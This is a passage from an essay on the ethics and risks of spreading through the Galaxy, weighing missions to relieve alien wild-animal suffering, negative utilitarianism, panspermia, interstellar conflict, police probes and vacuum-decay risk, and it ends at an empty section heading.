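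This is persuasive about a single child, but an ecosystem is different. Saving the prey starves the predators, and then the prey may multiply until they starve too. A mistake could spread across a planet and last for millions of years. Uncertainty about the consequences is a good reason to study the planet before intervening, but a poor one for never intervening. If animals would otherwise suffer there for 500 million years, spending the first thousand years on study would leave 99.9998% of that time to help. The thousand years of suffering would be terrible, but the probe would be much less likely to make things worse.

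### Ending life or redesigning it

There are two ways to end suffering on a planet, which Pearce calls retirement (ending sentient life there) and reprogramming (changing that life so that it no longer suffers). He favours reprogramming and has a plan for doing it on Earth. Contraceptives would replace starvation and predation as the control on animal numbers. Gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, would reduce the capacity for pain, and predators would become plant-eaters. AI would monitor every cubic metre of the planet to keep the system working.

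Pearce thinks evolution repeats itself enough for much the same blueprint to work on other planets. That seems optimistic about the details, since the genes he proposes to edit belong to Earth's animals, and alien life might not use DNA at all. Still, a machine able to cross the Galaxy might also work out an unfamiliar biochemistry, given enough time.

Retirement would probably be easier. Pearce rejects it in his talk as "politically unacceptable", but the goal of ending suffering gives no reason to prefer reprogramming, since neither a planet of blissful herbivores nor one of bare rock contains any suffering. Vinding defends part of this view in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022), arguing that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and that the end of sentience isn't bad in itself.

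R. N. Smart based the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism on this feature. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) replied to Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use it. Smart thought this plainly wicked. Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, but Smart argued that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override those principles.

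Smart's weapon, extended to the whole universe, becomes a fleet of replicating probes that kill everything they find. Pearce mentions that science fiction already has such machines, called berserkers, though their makers don't usually have kind motives.

In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), Pearce answers that planning the end of all sentient life could not be painless, since even thinking about it would distress people. He adds that the plan would fail because most people love life and would resist, so a sensible negative utilitarian should oppose it and work for a future in which everyone is happy. This is good practical advice, but Smart's ruler already has the weapon and doesn't need anyone's agreement. The reply is weaker still for the alien wildlife Pearce wants to rescue, because animals that have never heard of the probes can't dread them and nobody on their planet would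 need to be persuaded.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, compares traditional utilitarianism with its negative form. Suppose somebody could painlessly kill everyone in a paradise and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, even though nobody in the paradise was suffering. Knutsson finds killing to create more happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent something terrible. He concludes that people who prefer traditional utilitarianism need some other argument for their preference. That seems correct, but a person who finds both kinds of killing monstrous can reject both theories.

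Knutsson also lists reasons why a negative utilitarian might not want to destroy humanity in practice. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals and nobody left to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again. Humans who survived might also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, he writes, citing Pearce's rescue missions. Knutsson weighs these reasons against the possibility that survivors would spread suffering to other planets, and doesn't treat the matter as settled.

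The reply that people might rescue others works only if the goal has universal scope. A ruler who cared only about suffering on Earth could use the weapon and be finished, but one who cared about suffering everywhere would be destroying the only known civilization that might help. Even then, the reply gives the ruler a reason to spare people only while they are useful. If Pearce is right that digital machines feel nothing, the goal would allow the ruler to launch a fleet of them, wait until the fleet no longer needed people, and then use the weapon.

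A civilization can avoid the conclusion by caring about something else as well. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism by basing it on needs, including the need not to have one's autonomy diminished. When reducing the frustration of some would increase that of others, the theory calls for further ethical analysis instead of an immediate verdict. A rule against killing, or even a slight preference for happy life over bare rock, would also be enough to favour reprogramming wherever the two methods would remove suffering equally well. None of these additions has to make the civilization want more territory. For example, it could value the happiness of existing creatures without wanting to create more.

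### Whether the work ends

Pearce thinks nobody can ever wholly fulfil positive utilitarianism, because there could always be more happiness. Negative utilitarianism, he writes, "seems achievable in full", apart from past suffering and any that lies out of reach. However, suffering may later arise on a planet that has none today.

Retirement leaves a habitable planet behind, and since life started there once, it might start again. Reprogrammed animals could evolve to feel pain again, since a mutant that felt pain might avoid injury better than its neighbours and leave more offspring. Pearce similarly argues that refusing to have children won't end suffering, because natural selection would replace the people who refuse with people who don't. Life could also start on planets that have never had it. If each of the Galaxy's 250 billion stars had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing animals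 in any billion years, animals needing help would appear on another world about every 4 million years.

So a civilization with this goal has to leave an observer even where it finds no life. The observer would usually have plenty of warning before sentient life evolved. Earth had microbes for more than 3 billion years before it had animals, so a probe that found only microbes could wait, or remove them in time. Removing them would trouble a biocentrist, but by Pearce's standards it would do almost no harm.

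The goal then resembles keeping a cauldron full forever. It has a maximum, which the civilization can reach only by continuing to watch. Once every star has an observer, the work stops growing, and most observers would never need to intervene, but the work could still last an extremely long time. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life around M stars, the small red dwarfs that make up most of the Galaxy's stars, may be uncommon but could continue far into the future. The smallest of these stars can shine for trillions of years. Long before they burn out, the expansion of the universe will have cut the Local Group off from every galaxy beyond it, and the machines in those galaxies will have to keep recognizing suffering correctly when nobody at home can correct them.

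## Whether spreading out would reduce suffering or add to it

A civilization that wants as little suffering as possible has a reason to spread only if spreading lowers the total. Pearce's argument concerns the suffering that a mission could relieve. But a civilization able to send rescuers can also send settlers, animals and computers, and some of these might suffer. With an additive goal, it should go only if

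$$E[\text{suffering relieved}] > E[\text{suffering caused}].$$

Even people who care about suffering above everything else disagree about whether this holds.

### Tomasik's case for expecting more suffering

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% probability that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. He counts only suffering, so his estimate is compatible with colonization also creating a lot of happiness. The figure is a personal judgement, but he gives several reasons for it.

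One way spreading out could add to suffering is by spreading wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth. Humans might terraform other planets, changing their air and climate so that life from Earth can survive there. There may be many more planets that could support life than planets that already have it. We also know that Earth's animals can suffer, but we don't know whether aliens can. And a capsule of microbes is much easier to send than a machine that can redesign an ecosystem. Tomasik doubts that humanity would support rescue missions, since environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people might not want to spend the energy unless they planned to mine the planets.

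Tomasik (2014) expects most spacefaring life to be digital, so biological animals may not be the main problem. People might build virtual worlds for entertainment, with animals detailed enough to feel pain. A superintelligence might simulate evolution on vast numbers of planets to learn what aliens are like. Even ordinary software might contain what he calls suffering subroutines, processes similar enough to the pain programs in our brains that we would consider them to suffer.

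He combines these worries with an argument about energy. Life on a planet can use only the starlight that reaches it, and Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. A civilization that turned a third of the Sun's output into usable power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, would have over 700 million times as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. If it used all that power for computing, relieving all the suffering on a planet like Earth would offset what the computing added only if the computing involved less than a 700-millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on the planet. Tomasik thinks colonization would probably increase suffering even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and the colonists were committed to helping them.

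However, the computing might contain no suffering. If Pearce is right that digital computers can't be conscious, the energy argument fails and the worry about simulations is unfounded. But the multiplier is so large that even a small chance that he is wrong matters a great deal. If there is a 1% chance that computing contains a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on Earth, the expected suffering for each star used this way is about seven times Earth's.

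It's also odd to imagine colonists who care deeply about alien animals but not about their own computers. A civilization that wanted to end suffering everywhere would count both. The 70% figure therefore applies more to humanity, whose members want many different things, than to a civilization with this one goal. Tomasik would presumably reply that the civilization may not keep following that goal. Competition could favour whoever expands fastest, or people could build an AI with a different goal. He also mentions Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even a unified government might rush to build more powerful successors if it feared alien rivals, without being able to check those successors' goals.

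### If someone else might come later

Tomasik considers the possibility that aliens would colonize our region of space if humans didn't. Suppose colonization guided by humane values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien colonization would cause 1 unit. If $P$ is the chance that aliens come later, staying home causes $P$ units of suffering in expectation. Humans should then go first only if $P$ is above 50%.

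Now let $Q$ be the chance that humane values lose control of the human wave, which would then cause as much suffering as the alien one. Going first is better only if

$$P > Q \times 1 + (1-Q) \times 0.5.$$

With $Q = 0.5$, the threshold is 75%. Tomasik thinks a probability that high would be hard to justify, given how little anyone knows about why we see no aliens.

In another version, the danger is a rogue AI that would cause $h$ units of suffering, and aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. If that chance is again 50%, the threshold is

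$$P > \frac{h + 0.5}{h + 1}.$$

This figure is 50% if a rogue AI causes no suffering and about 95% if it causes ten times as much as ordinary aliens. Humans and aliens both risk creating a rogue AI, so the more suffering one would cause, the less difference humans' greater compassion makes.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and Tomasik isn't sure that humans would cause less suffering than aliens. Computers built by humans might run minds more like ours, which would be more likely to suffer in ways we recognize. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are more confident that human colonization would be less bad than alien colonization. They add that if humans died out, another species might evolve on Earth and colonize space, but that later colonizers would probably reach a smaller region. A smaller region raises Tomasik's thresholds. By Ord's figures,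 a delay of a billion years puts about 20% of the reachable galaxies out of range. If aliens who started nearby at that time caused 0.8 units of suffering instead of 1, the thresholds would rise from 50% and 75% to 62.5% and about 94%.

### Relieving suffering that already exists

Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether preventing human extinction is good, and most of their answer depends on what humanity would do in space. They accept that if the universe is otherwise empty, colonizing it looks bad to someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering. They also argue, more hopefully, that the universe may already contain much that is bad, and that future people could relieve it.

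They offer a rough calculation, which they describe as wild guesses:

1. There is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that we would care about if we knew more.
2. If so, future agents will spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving what is bad about them.
3. Future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones, such as cruelty.
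4. A given amount of resources can create as much that is bad as it can relieve.

The opposed aims use 2.5% (1/40) of the resources to create new suffering. Relief uses $0.20 \times 0.25 \times (1 - 1/40)$, or about 5%. On these figures, humanity would relieve about twice as much suffering as it caused. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, since there may not be enough suffering out there to use up a quarter of the altruistic resources.

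The answer depends heavily on the 40 to 1 ratio. The two sides balance at 21 to 1. At 10 to 1, relief uses 4.5% and harm uses 10%, so humanity makes things worse. The high ratio comes from the idea that future agents will rarely want the exact opposite of what we would want after careful reflection, and are more likely to share our values or care about something unrelated. That seems reasonable for most values, but suffering can increase without anybody wanting it to. For example, a person who fills a planet with animals out of love for nature could add suffering, and would probably describe the project as altruistic. Civilizations that spread widely are also likely to contain many people who think that more life is better.

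A bigger problem is that the calculation includes only deliberate harm. It assumes that what future agents do for their own benefit will, on average, make no difference to what is already out there, and it leaves out any new suffering they cause as a side effect. But most of Tomasik's examples are side effects. Someone could run a simulation in which an animal suffers without wanting it to suffer. If side effects caused as much suffering as another 2.5% of the resources devoted to deliberate harm, they would cancel the whole advantage.

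The calculation also gives only limited support to missions for alien animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's examples of what might already exist are stranger, including the possibility that fundamental physics has moral importance. They expect most of the benefit to come from things nobody has thought of yet.

### Seeding lifeless planets

Some people want to spread life by directed panspermia, which means sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that ecosystems will evolve there. Sivula (2022) sets out the case for it in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*. Earth will remain habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last far longer around other stars. If life is valuable in itself and may be rare, humanity has a reason to send it there, perhaps soon, in case humanity destroys itself first. Sivula imagines the last person on Earth, who could save fragments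 of life with a fair amount of effort but decides not to. He thinks most of us would say she did wrong. But he also takes seriously the objection that seeding planets would multiply suffering, and concludes that directed panspermia could be supremely good or supremely bad.

O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that a mission to seed another planet with microbes would probably do more harm than good if sentient animals evolved there. Wild animals on Earth suffer because of general features of natural selection, so we should expect the same on the new planet. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* explains O'Brien's argument that evolution favours scarcity and antagonism, which tend to go with suffering. It adds, much as Pearce does, that evolution may favour pain directly. O'Brien also argues that people who create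 sentient beings have duties to them, which the senders of microbes could never fulfil because they would probably have been dead for billions of years by the time the first animal evolved.

If O'Brien is right about evolution, the case for rescue missions also gets stronger, because any animals that have already evolved on other planets are probably suffering. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has reason to oppose seeding and to support looking for planets where life arose on its own.

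Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until people can better predict its long-term results. According to Centauri Dreams, they estimate that the expansion of the universe puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of reach every year. Somebody who wants as much life as possible would lose a lot by waiting, but a civilization that wants as little suffering as possible loses nothing when a lifeless planet drifts out of reach. For that civilization, the harm of delay comes from planets where animals are already suffering. Waiting also keeps the choice open, whereas a new biosphere might last for trillions of years and be very hard to remove.

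However, a moratorium may be hard to maintain. Soryl and Sandberg think a one-kilogram container could carry the microbes, so a small group might be able to launch one without anybody else's agreement.

### War between colonies

*Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) concludes that spreading through the universe could make human annihilation more likely. In an article for the journal *Futures*, Torres also argues that it would cause enormous suffering. Torres expects settlers on different worlds to develop into separate species with different religions and political systems, and compares their situation to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's account of people who live in fear of each other because they have no common ruler. The colonies would either be fighting their neighbours or worrying about an attack.

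Ćirković, who made the case for the stay-at-home city-state in 2008, defends colonization in his reply to Torres, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He argues that war between stars would hardly ever be worthwhile. An attacker would have to send forces over enormous distances, while the defenders would already be in place and could destroy whatever the attacker had come to take. The attacker could also use billions of undefended stars instead. Ćirković dismisses Torres's fear of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, calculating that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take all the energy in more than 3,000 Suns, and tens of millions of years. He expects diversity to develop on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. Preventing it would require a repressive government, which might cause more suffering than the diversity would.

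Ćirković is persuasive about wars of plunder, but less so when he says that postbiological civilizations will leave aggression behind because it comes from natural selection, since they could have new reasons to fight. Colonies could also cause suffering without fighting anyone. Torres also expects that, among so many colonies, at least one would run simulations full of beings in agony. If ten million independent colonies each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one doing it would be about 99.995%. A civilization with an all-or-nothing goal would almost certainly fail, while one with an additive goal would expect about ten such colonies.

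Ćirković replies that Torres ignores the benefits of such simulations, which he says would counterbalance the suffering "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". That is wrong for strict negative utilitarianism and Ajantaival's minimalist views, on which no amount of happiness makes up for suffering. The problem is even worse if defenders have an overwhelming advantage in war, as Ćirković argues, because nobody could then invade a colony to stop it from tormenting the minds in its computers.

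Settlers may also stop listening to the people who sent them. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) points out that messages between stars take years, that settlers would have no obligation to stay in contact, and that the risk grows with time and with each further split. Even a civilization that founds its first colony with excellent values could therefore have little influence over much later ones.

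Ćirković's better reply is that staying at home doesn't end suffering. If humanity never leaves and eventually dies out, wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and on any other planet that has them, and aliens may colonize space anyway. This is a good objection to treating an uncolonized universe as safe. But it supports leaving only if the people who leave help the animals without adding to their number.

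### A mission that only monitors and intervenes

Terraformed planets, virtual worlds and rival colonies all come from settlement or heavy computing. To end suffering on other planets, a civilization needs only a presence in each star system, usually one small machine with nothing living on board. That requires no colonists and may not require much computing. If such a mission caused no suffering of its own, Tomasik's thresholds wouldn't apply, and the mission would be worth sending as long as it relieved some suffering, even if no aliens ever came.

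It may be hard to avoid causing any suffering, though. Before changing an alien ecosystem, a probe should predict the effects, and it might do so by simulating the animals. It could often use simple models, just as people can predict fish populations without modelling a fish's brain. But to predict whether a genetic change would remove an animal's pain, it might have to simulate the brain in detail, and the simulated animal might suffer.

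Suppose a probe rehearses its plan a thousand times, each time simulating a century of life on the whole planet, and the simulated animals suffer as much as real ones. The rehearsals would contain as much suffering as leaving the planet alone for 100,000 years. That is a terrible amount, but only 0.02% of what the animals would experience over 500 million years. If the plan would fail without the rehearsals, they are probably worth it. A civilization might still prefer slower methods, such as trying each change on a few animals first.

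The amount of computing also depends on how the mission ends the suffering. Pearce's reprogrammed planets need an AI that watches every cubic metre, possibly forever. Removing all sentient life from a planet would take less computing, because the planet would then need only an occasional check, but most people would find this method more disturbing.

### Whether it would stay that way

A probe that can copy itself and build a launcher can probably also build a city or a moon-sized computer, and only its instructions would prevent it. Corbet compares his worry about destructive probes to present fears about AI. The instructions might also change for political reasons. Tomasik suspects that most people would support a rescue mission only in return for mining rights. If he is right, settlers might follow the probes and use whatever the probes had built.

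It's possible to work out how reliable a mission would have to be. Suppose a share $f$ of $N$ stars have suffering nearby, one unit each. With probability $p$, the mission goes so badly wrong that every star ends up with $h$ units. Otherwise, it ends all the suffering. If the civilization stays at home, the total is $fN$. If it sends the mission, the expected total is $phN$. So it should go only if

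$$p < \frac{f}{h}.$$

If 1% of stars have a planet of suffering animals and a failed mission would leave that much suffering at every star, spreading out reduces expected suffering only if the chance of failure is below 1%. If only one star in a billion has such a planet, the chance of failure has to be below one in a billion. If failed probes would then build computers that suffer a thousand times as much as a planet of animals, it has to be below one in a trillion. It's hard to see how anyone could be that confident about machines that will operate for billions of years.

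This is close to the worst case, since most faulty probes would stop working. But it shows that searching every star for suffering becomes more dangerous the rarer suffering is. A civilization with an additive goal would have some reason to visit even very unpromising stars if visits carried no risk of causing harm, but if each visit carries a small risk, it may do better to skip them.

One way to make the mission safer is to send probes only to planets that show some sign of life, which would increase the share of visits that could do any good. Another is to send probes that can't copy themselves, so that a fault in one would affect only one star. The civilization could then learn from early failures and stop, if the people in charge still wanted to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the option to stop is worth least in the worst futures, because the people or machines in control wouldn't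 use it. Both precautions would leave some stars unvisited, so a civilization that cares about suffering everywhere might expect less of it in total if it doesn't try to reach every star.

The comparison changes again if other people are going to settle space regardless. Tomasik expects this, and despite his 70% estimate he doesn't recommend trying to stop them. He thinks people who want to reduce suffering would achieve more by accepting colonization in exchange for safeguards, such as promises not to spread wildlife or run simulations that suffer. But a promise about simulations a thousand light-years away is of little use unless somebody there can check that the colonists are keeping it.

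## Enforcing a rule everywhere

A civilization can keep its own promises without going anywhere. For example, if it has promised never to launch replicating probes, it only has to refrain from launching them. It needs machines at distant stars only if it also wants everyone else to do the same.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described this difference in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint limits what an agent may do, whatever goals it is pursuing. What Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights is the goal of having as few violations of rights as possible, whoever commits them. In his example, punishing a man known to be innocent might calm a mob enraged by a crime, and so prevent many worse violations. An agent pursuing the goal should then punish him, but an agent bound by a side constraint against violating rights may not.

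The same contrast applies to other rules. The goal of having no breaches anywhere has universal scope, whether it is additive or all-or-nothing. A civilization with only a constraint against breaking the rule itself rejects any plan in which it would do so and ignores other people's breaches. The constraint applies wherever the civilization acts, even at distant stars, but gives it no reason to go there.

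The additive goal and the constraint can lead to opposite actions. The easiest way to stop others from launching replicating probes may be to launch some first, so a civilization with the additive goal might break its own ban once to prevent a million breaches. A civilization with the constraint couldn't launch any, even if it knew its neighbours were about to. Banning only unauthorized probes avoids the contradiction, but leaves open who can authorize a probe.

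### Getting there first

Armstrong and Sandberg point out that even if most of a civilization wants to leave the universe alone, some of its members probably won't. Utilitarians might want to fill other galaxies with happy lives, and some religious groups and space enthusiasts would also want to go. Criminals or oppressed minorities might want to get away. As the civilization's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups will have enough to launch a few probes of their own.

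Catching fugitives after they leave could be very difficult. If they travel at 80% of the speed of light and the police follow a century later at 99%, the police catch them 521 years after the escape, 417 light-years away, assuming the police know which way to go. The fugitives could have stopped and built more probes anywhere along the route. If the fugitives also travel at 99% of the speed of light, the police never catch them.

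Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the dominant group should reach other star systems before anyone else does. Even if the group had no use for the universe, it would have to cover most of it with police probes, which could sit unobtrusively in each system and prevent unauthorized changes. In *Silence in the sky* (2013), an Oxford University news release about their paper, Armstrong calls pre-emption "perhaps the best reason for expansion".

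Controlling launches at home would take much less work than sending police probes everywhere. A civilization confined to one planetary system might be able to inspect every large launcher, and its rule would then hold everywhere without police probes. Inspection gets harder once people live around several stars, and one missed launch may be enough to defeat it. Controlling launches also does nothing about aliens, which is why Armstrong and Sandberg think that even a civilization with complete control over its own members might expand.

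They imagine two civilizations that would both be happy to see the universe left alone. Neither can be sure of the other, and each knows that the other has the same worry. They argue that neither has a good reason to hold back, since going first always minimizes the risk. Whether that follows depends on the payoffs. Here is one possible set, showing the value to a civilization of each combination of choices:

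| | The other stays home | The other sends probes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay home** | 10 | 0 |
| **Send police probes** | 9.9 | 5 |

If $q$ is the chance that the other civilization stays home, staying is worth $10q$ and going is worth $9.9q + 5(1-q)$. The civilization should stay only if $q$ is above 98%. The threshold is this high because unobtrusive police leave the universe almost unchanged, so going first gives up very little. But if there is also a 5% chance that the fleet malfunctions and ruins everything, the threshold falls to 89%. The argument for pre-emption is therefore strong only if the civilization is much more confident that its own fleet will work than that the other civilization will stay home.

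### A ban on galaxy-ending acts

Some rules matter because a single breach could harm everyone. Suppose each of $N$ star systems independently has a probability $p$ of doing something that destroys the whole Galaxy. The chance that at least one of them does it is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Chance per system | 1,000 systems | 1 million systems | 100 billion systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Practically 100% |
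| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | Practically 100% |
| One in ten trillion | 0.00000001% | 0.00001% | 1% |

To keep the total below 1% across 100 billion systems, $p$ has to be below about one in ten trillion over the whole period. If the limit has to hold for a billion years, the chance per system per century has to be below one in $10^{20}$.

This calculation is central to Stone (2025), *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, which challenges the common view that humanity becomes safer by spreading out. Stone accepts that other settlements would survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on one planet. But the essay lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilization of any size, including hostile replicating probes, and Stone thinks there are probably at least as many that nobody has thought of. With enough independent settlements and enough time, Stone considers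 a disaster almost inevitable.

In a 2026 sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone credits Toby Ord with the observation that settling more places makes a civilization safer at first and then less safe. For example, suppose each settlement has a 1% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everyone. With one settlement, the chance of losing everything in a century is about 1%. With five, it is about one in 200 million, nearly all of it from the risk that one settlement destroys everyone. Each settlement after that raises the chance, which reaches 63% with a billion settlements.

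Stone thinks the most likely motive for such an act is a wish to end suffering across the Galaxy. R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could painlessly kill the whole human race. The equivalent here would be a weapon that could do the same to everyone within reach. A civilization that cared only about ending suffering might want to use such a weapon, so one universal goal could create the need for another.

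### Could anyone destroy the universe?

Vacuum decay is the danger that best fits the calculation. The vacuum, which is the state of the fields that fill empty space, may be only metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but a state of lower energy exists. If a large enough bubble of that lower-energy state formed anywhere, it would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Any warning would arrive barely ahead of the bubble, so police could help only by preventing it from forming.

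*Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether anyone could cause this deliberately, puts the chance at around 25%. The estimate combines two possibilities:

1. There is a 70% chance that the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, makes our vacuum metastable. If it does, an advanced civilization has a 10% chance of being able to trigger decay with an exact arrangement of Higgs particles, and a 6% chance with tiny black holes. That gives about 10% overall.
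2. There is an 80% chance that a future theory of quantum gravity will reveal other, lower-energy states, and a 20% chance that someone could then trigger a decay into one. That gives 16%.

The Higgs method needs less than a kilojoule of energy, enough to warm a cup of water by about a degree. The difficulty is getting a huge number of Higgs particles to converge on a tiny region in one precise quantum state. The essay describes even the first steps as fantastical. Making the tiny black holes with existing methods might require a particle accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

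Physicists disagree sharply about whether artificial vacuum decay is possible. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 20 of them. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum is metastable. When asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay in a metastable vacuum, 11 answered 0% and five answered between 90% and 100%. The paper reports an average of 18.8%, but five answers of at least 90% would bring the average of 20 answers to at least 22.5%. The average isn't very informative anyway, because so few respondents gave an answer near it.

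Some of the physicists who answered 0% argued that if anyone could trigger decay, nature would already have done so, because cosmic rays have been colliding for billions of years at energies far above those of any human machine. *Destroying the universe* accepts this as good evidence that the next few generations of particle colliders are safe. But it argues that natural collisions at these energies involve only two particles, or very occasionally three, while the Higgs method requires large, carefully arranged groups. That seems right, so the cosmic-ray argument doesn't settle whether a civilization with the resources of a galaxy could trigger decay.

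This disagreement changes the calculation, because the laws of physics are the same in every star system. If vacuum decay is impossible to trigger, $p$ is zero everywhere. With a 25% chance that it is possible, the total risk is

$$0.25 \times \left[1-(1-p)^N\right],$$

which can't exceed 25% however many systems there are. A million systems with a one-in-a-million chance each give 16% instead of 63%. Stone's word "inevitable" is therefore too strong for any one speculative danger. But the required standard of safety hardly changes. To keep the total below 1% across 100 billion systems, $p$ could be about four times as high as before, or one in 2.5 trillion.

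### Stone's proposals and the replies

Stone's 2025 essay says that a government able to prevent these disasters would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would have to know every way of causing a disaster, observe anyone attempting one and have the power to stop them, which Stone says basically describes God. It would also have to deal with any new alien civilizations.

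The sequel looks for something less demanding. Stone argues that the danger arises when many actors make their own decisions and each is powerful enough to cause a disaster, so removing any one of these features would help. One proposal is to limit how many stars anyone may own, with a single enforcer allowed to own more. This suits vacuum decay quite well if triggering it takes an enormous machine that police could see being built. However, several small civilizations might pool their resources, and the enforcer has to spread out enough to respond quickly while staying strong enough everywhere to win. Jacob Watts proposes building monitors into every civilization's equipment. They would delete whatever wasn't relevant and raise an alarm if someone tried to create a false vacuum, leaving others to intervene.

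Stone also considers limiting the number of actors to very few, which a civilization could do by not expanding, but rejects this because it would waste most of the universe's resources. A civilization with modest wants has no such objection. If it sends out no settlers, it has nobody to police at distant stars except aliens and people who escape. The calculation for 100 billion systems is then mainly an argument against settling them. It supports sending police only if others may already be there or may appear later.

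One commenter on the 2025 essay argued that humanity would almost certainly build superintelligence before it had an interstellar civilization. The superintelligence would then control everything that settlers could physically do, so dangers from within the civilization wouldn't arise. Stone replied that AI might speed up technology enough to launch a mission before anyone had built a superintelligence to govern it, but conceded that later, faster ships could probably catch up. Another commenter expected AI monitors to travel with the settlers and enforce the law. Both objections give reasons to think disaster is less likely, but they assume there will be police in every settled system, so they support Stone's main point about enforcement.

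Others doubted that most of the listed dangers could destroy a whole galactic civilization. A distant attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small target, and the target can keep changing course unpredictably. Changing course may work against lasers and fast projectiles, but not against vacuum decay, which some settlements might at best outrun. In a simple model in *Destroying the universe*, colonists spread at the speed of light and some of the galaxies they settle trigger decay. The survivors are the galaxies at the frontier, because a bubble of decay that starts behind them never catches up. If the colonists are slow enough for the bubbles to overtake them, almost nothing survives.

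### Leaving young civilizations alone

A rule can also require non-interference. According to John Ball's 1973 zoo hypothesis, we see no aliens because they are deliberately leaving us alone, perhaps to protect the Earth as a kind of nature reserve. Under Martyn Fogg's 1987 interdict hypothesis, aliens have similarly banned contact with us, for their own sake as well as ours.

A civilization that merely prefers not to meddle has a constraint on its own actions. Ivliev suggests that it might still watch living worlds without landing on them, for example from airless bodies nearby. But a civilization that wants Earth left alone has to stop others from meddling as well. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) presents the zoo hypothesis as the most plausible way to reconcile a Galaxy full of advanced civilizations with the lack of evidence for them, but doubts even this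 explanation because there seems to be no reason for them all to follow the same rules.

One answer is that the first civilization could have taught its rule to all the later ones. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan tested this idea with computer models. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, calculates

$$H = c^2(\Delta t)^2 - (\Delta r)^2,$$

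where $\Delta t$ is the time between the appearance of one civilization and the next, $\Delta r$ is the distance between them and $c$ is the speed of light. If $H$ is negative, the later civilization develops before it can hear from the earlier one. For example, two civilizations 60,000 light-years apart have to appear at least 60,000 years apart for the earlier one to have any influence in time.

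In Forgan's simple model, which scatters civilizations at random around a ring of the Galaxy, this chain of influence breaks repeatedly. In his more detailed simulation, where complex life is rare, the chain broke at least once in each of 30 runs. Adding more civilizations didn't help, because they appeared closer together in time but not close enough in space to make up for the shorter gaps in time.

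Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, counts how many separate groups civilizations form. A civilization joins a group if it hears from the group's oldest member before it can develop its own customs about contact; otherwise, it starts a new one. The Galaxy usually ends up with several "cliques". A single club forms only if civilizations typically last much longer than a million years and all appear quite close together in time, which Forgan considers unlikely. Cliques might later agree on a common rule, but they might also abandon treaties they once respected. Forgan thinks that if the whole Galaxy follows one rule, somebody probably imposed it by political or military means.

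These results are good evidence against a rule that spreads by example, but weaker evidence against one enforced by machines. Police probes can work without anyone adopting their makers' customs, as long as they arrive in time, and they can go on working after their makers have died out. Michael Hart calculated that at a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization would need a lead of about 650,000 years to have probes throughout the Galaxy. In Forgan's simple model, the gap between the first two civilizations reached 2 billion years in the most extreme case. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly point out that if an early civilization's probes stop anyone else from building probes, and arriving first gives a large enough advantage, a single decision could impose a zoo on everyone without any agreement between cultures.

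Holding the galaxy may be harder than reaching it. In the model from *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), even civilizations that spread vigorously left large pockets empty, and a civilization kept the entire galaxy indefinitely only in the limiting case of infinite growth. But the model's colonists died out on planets with poor conditions for life, which wouldn't affect a machine on an asteroid.

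A zoo would also have to keep out anyone trying to rescue the animals. Two civilizations with local goals can both succeed, since filling one cauldron doesn't stop anyone from filling another. But if one civilization wants no suffering anywhere and another wants nobody to interfere with any living world, they can't both get what they want on a planet of suffering animals. Neither needs the planet's resources, so even unlimited resources wouldn't settle the dispute.

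### Keeping the police to the rule

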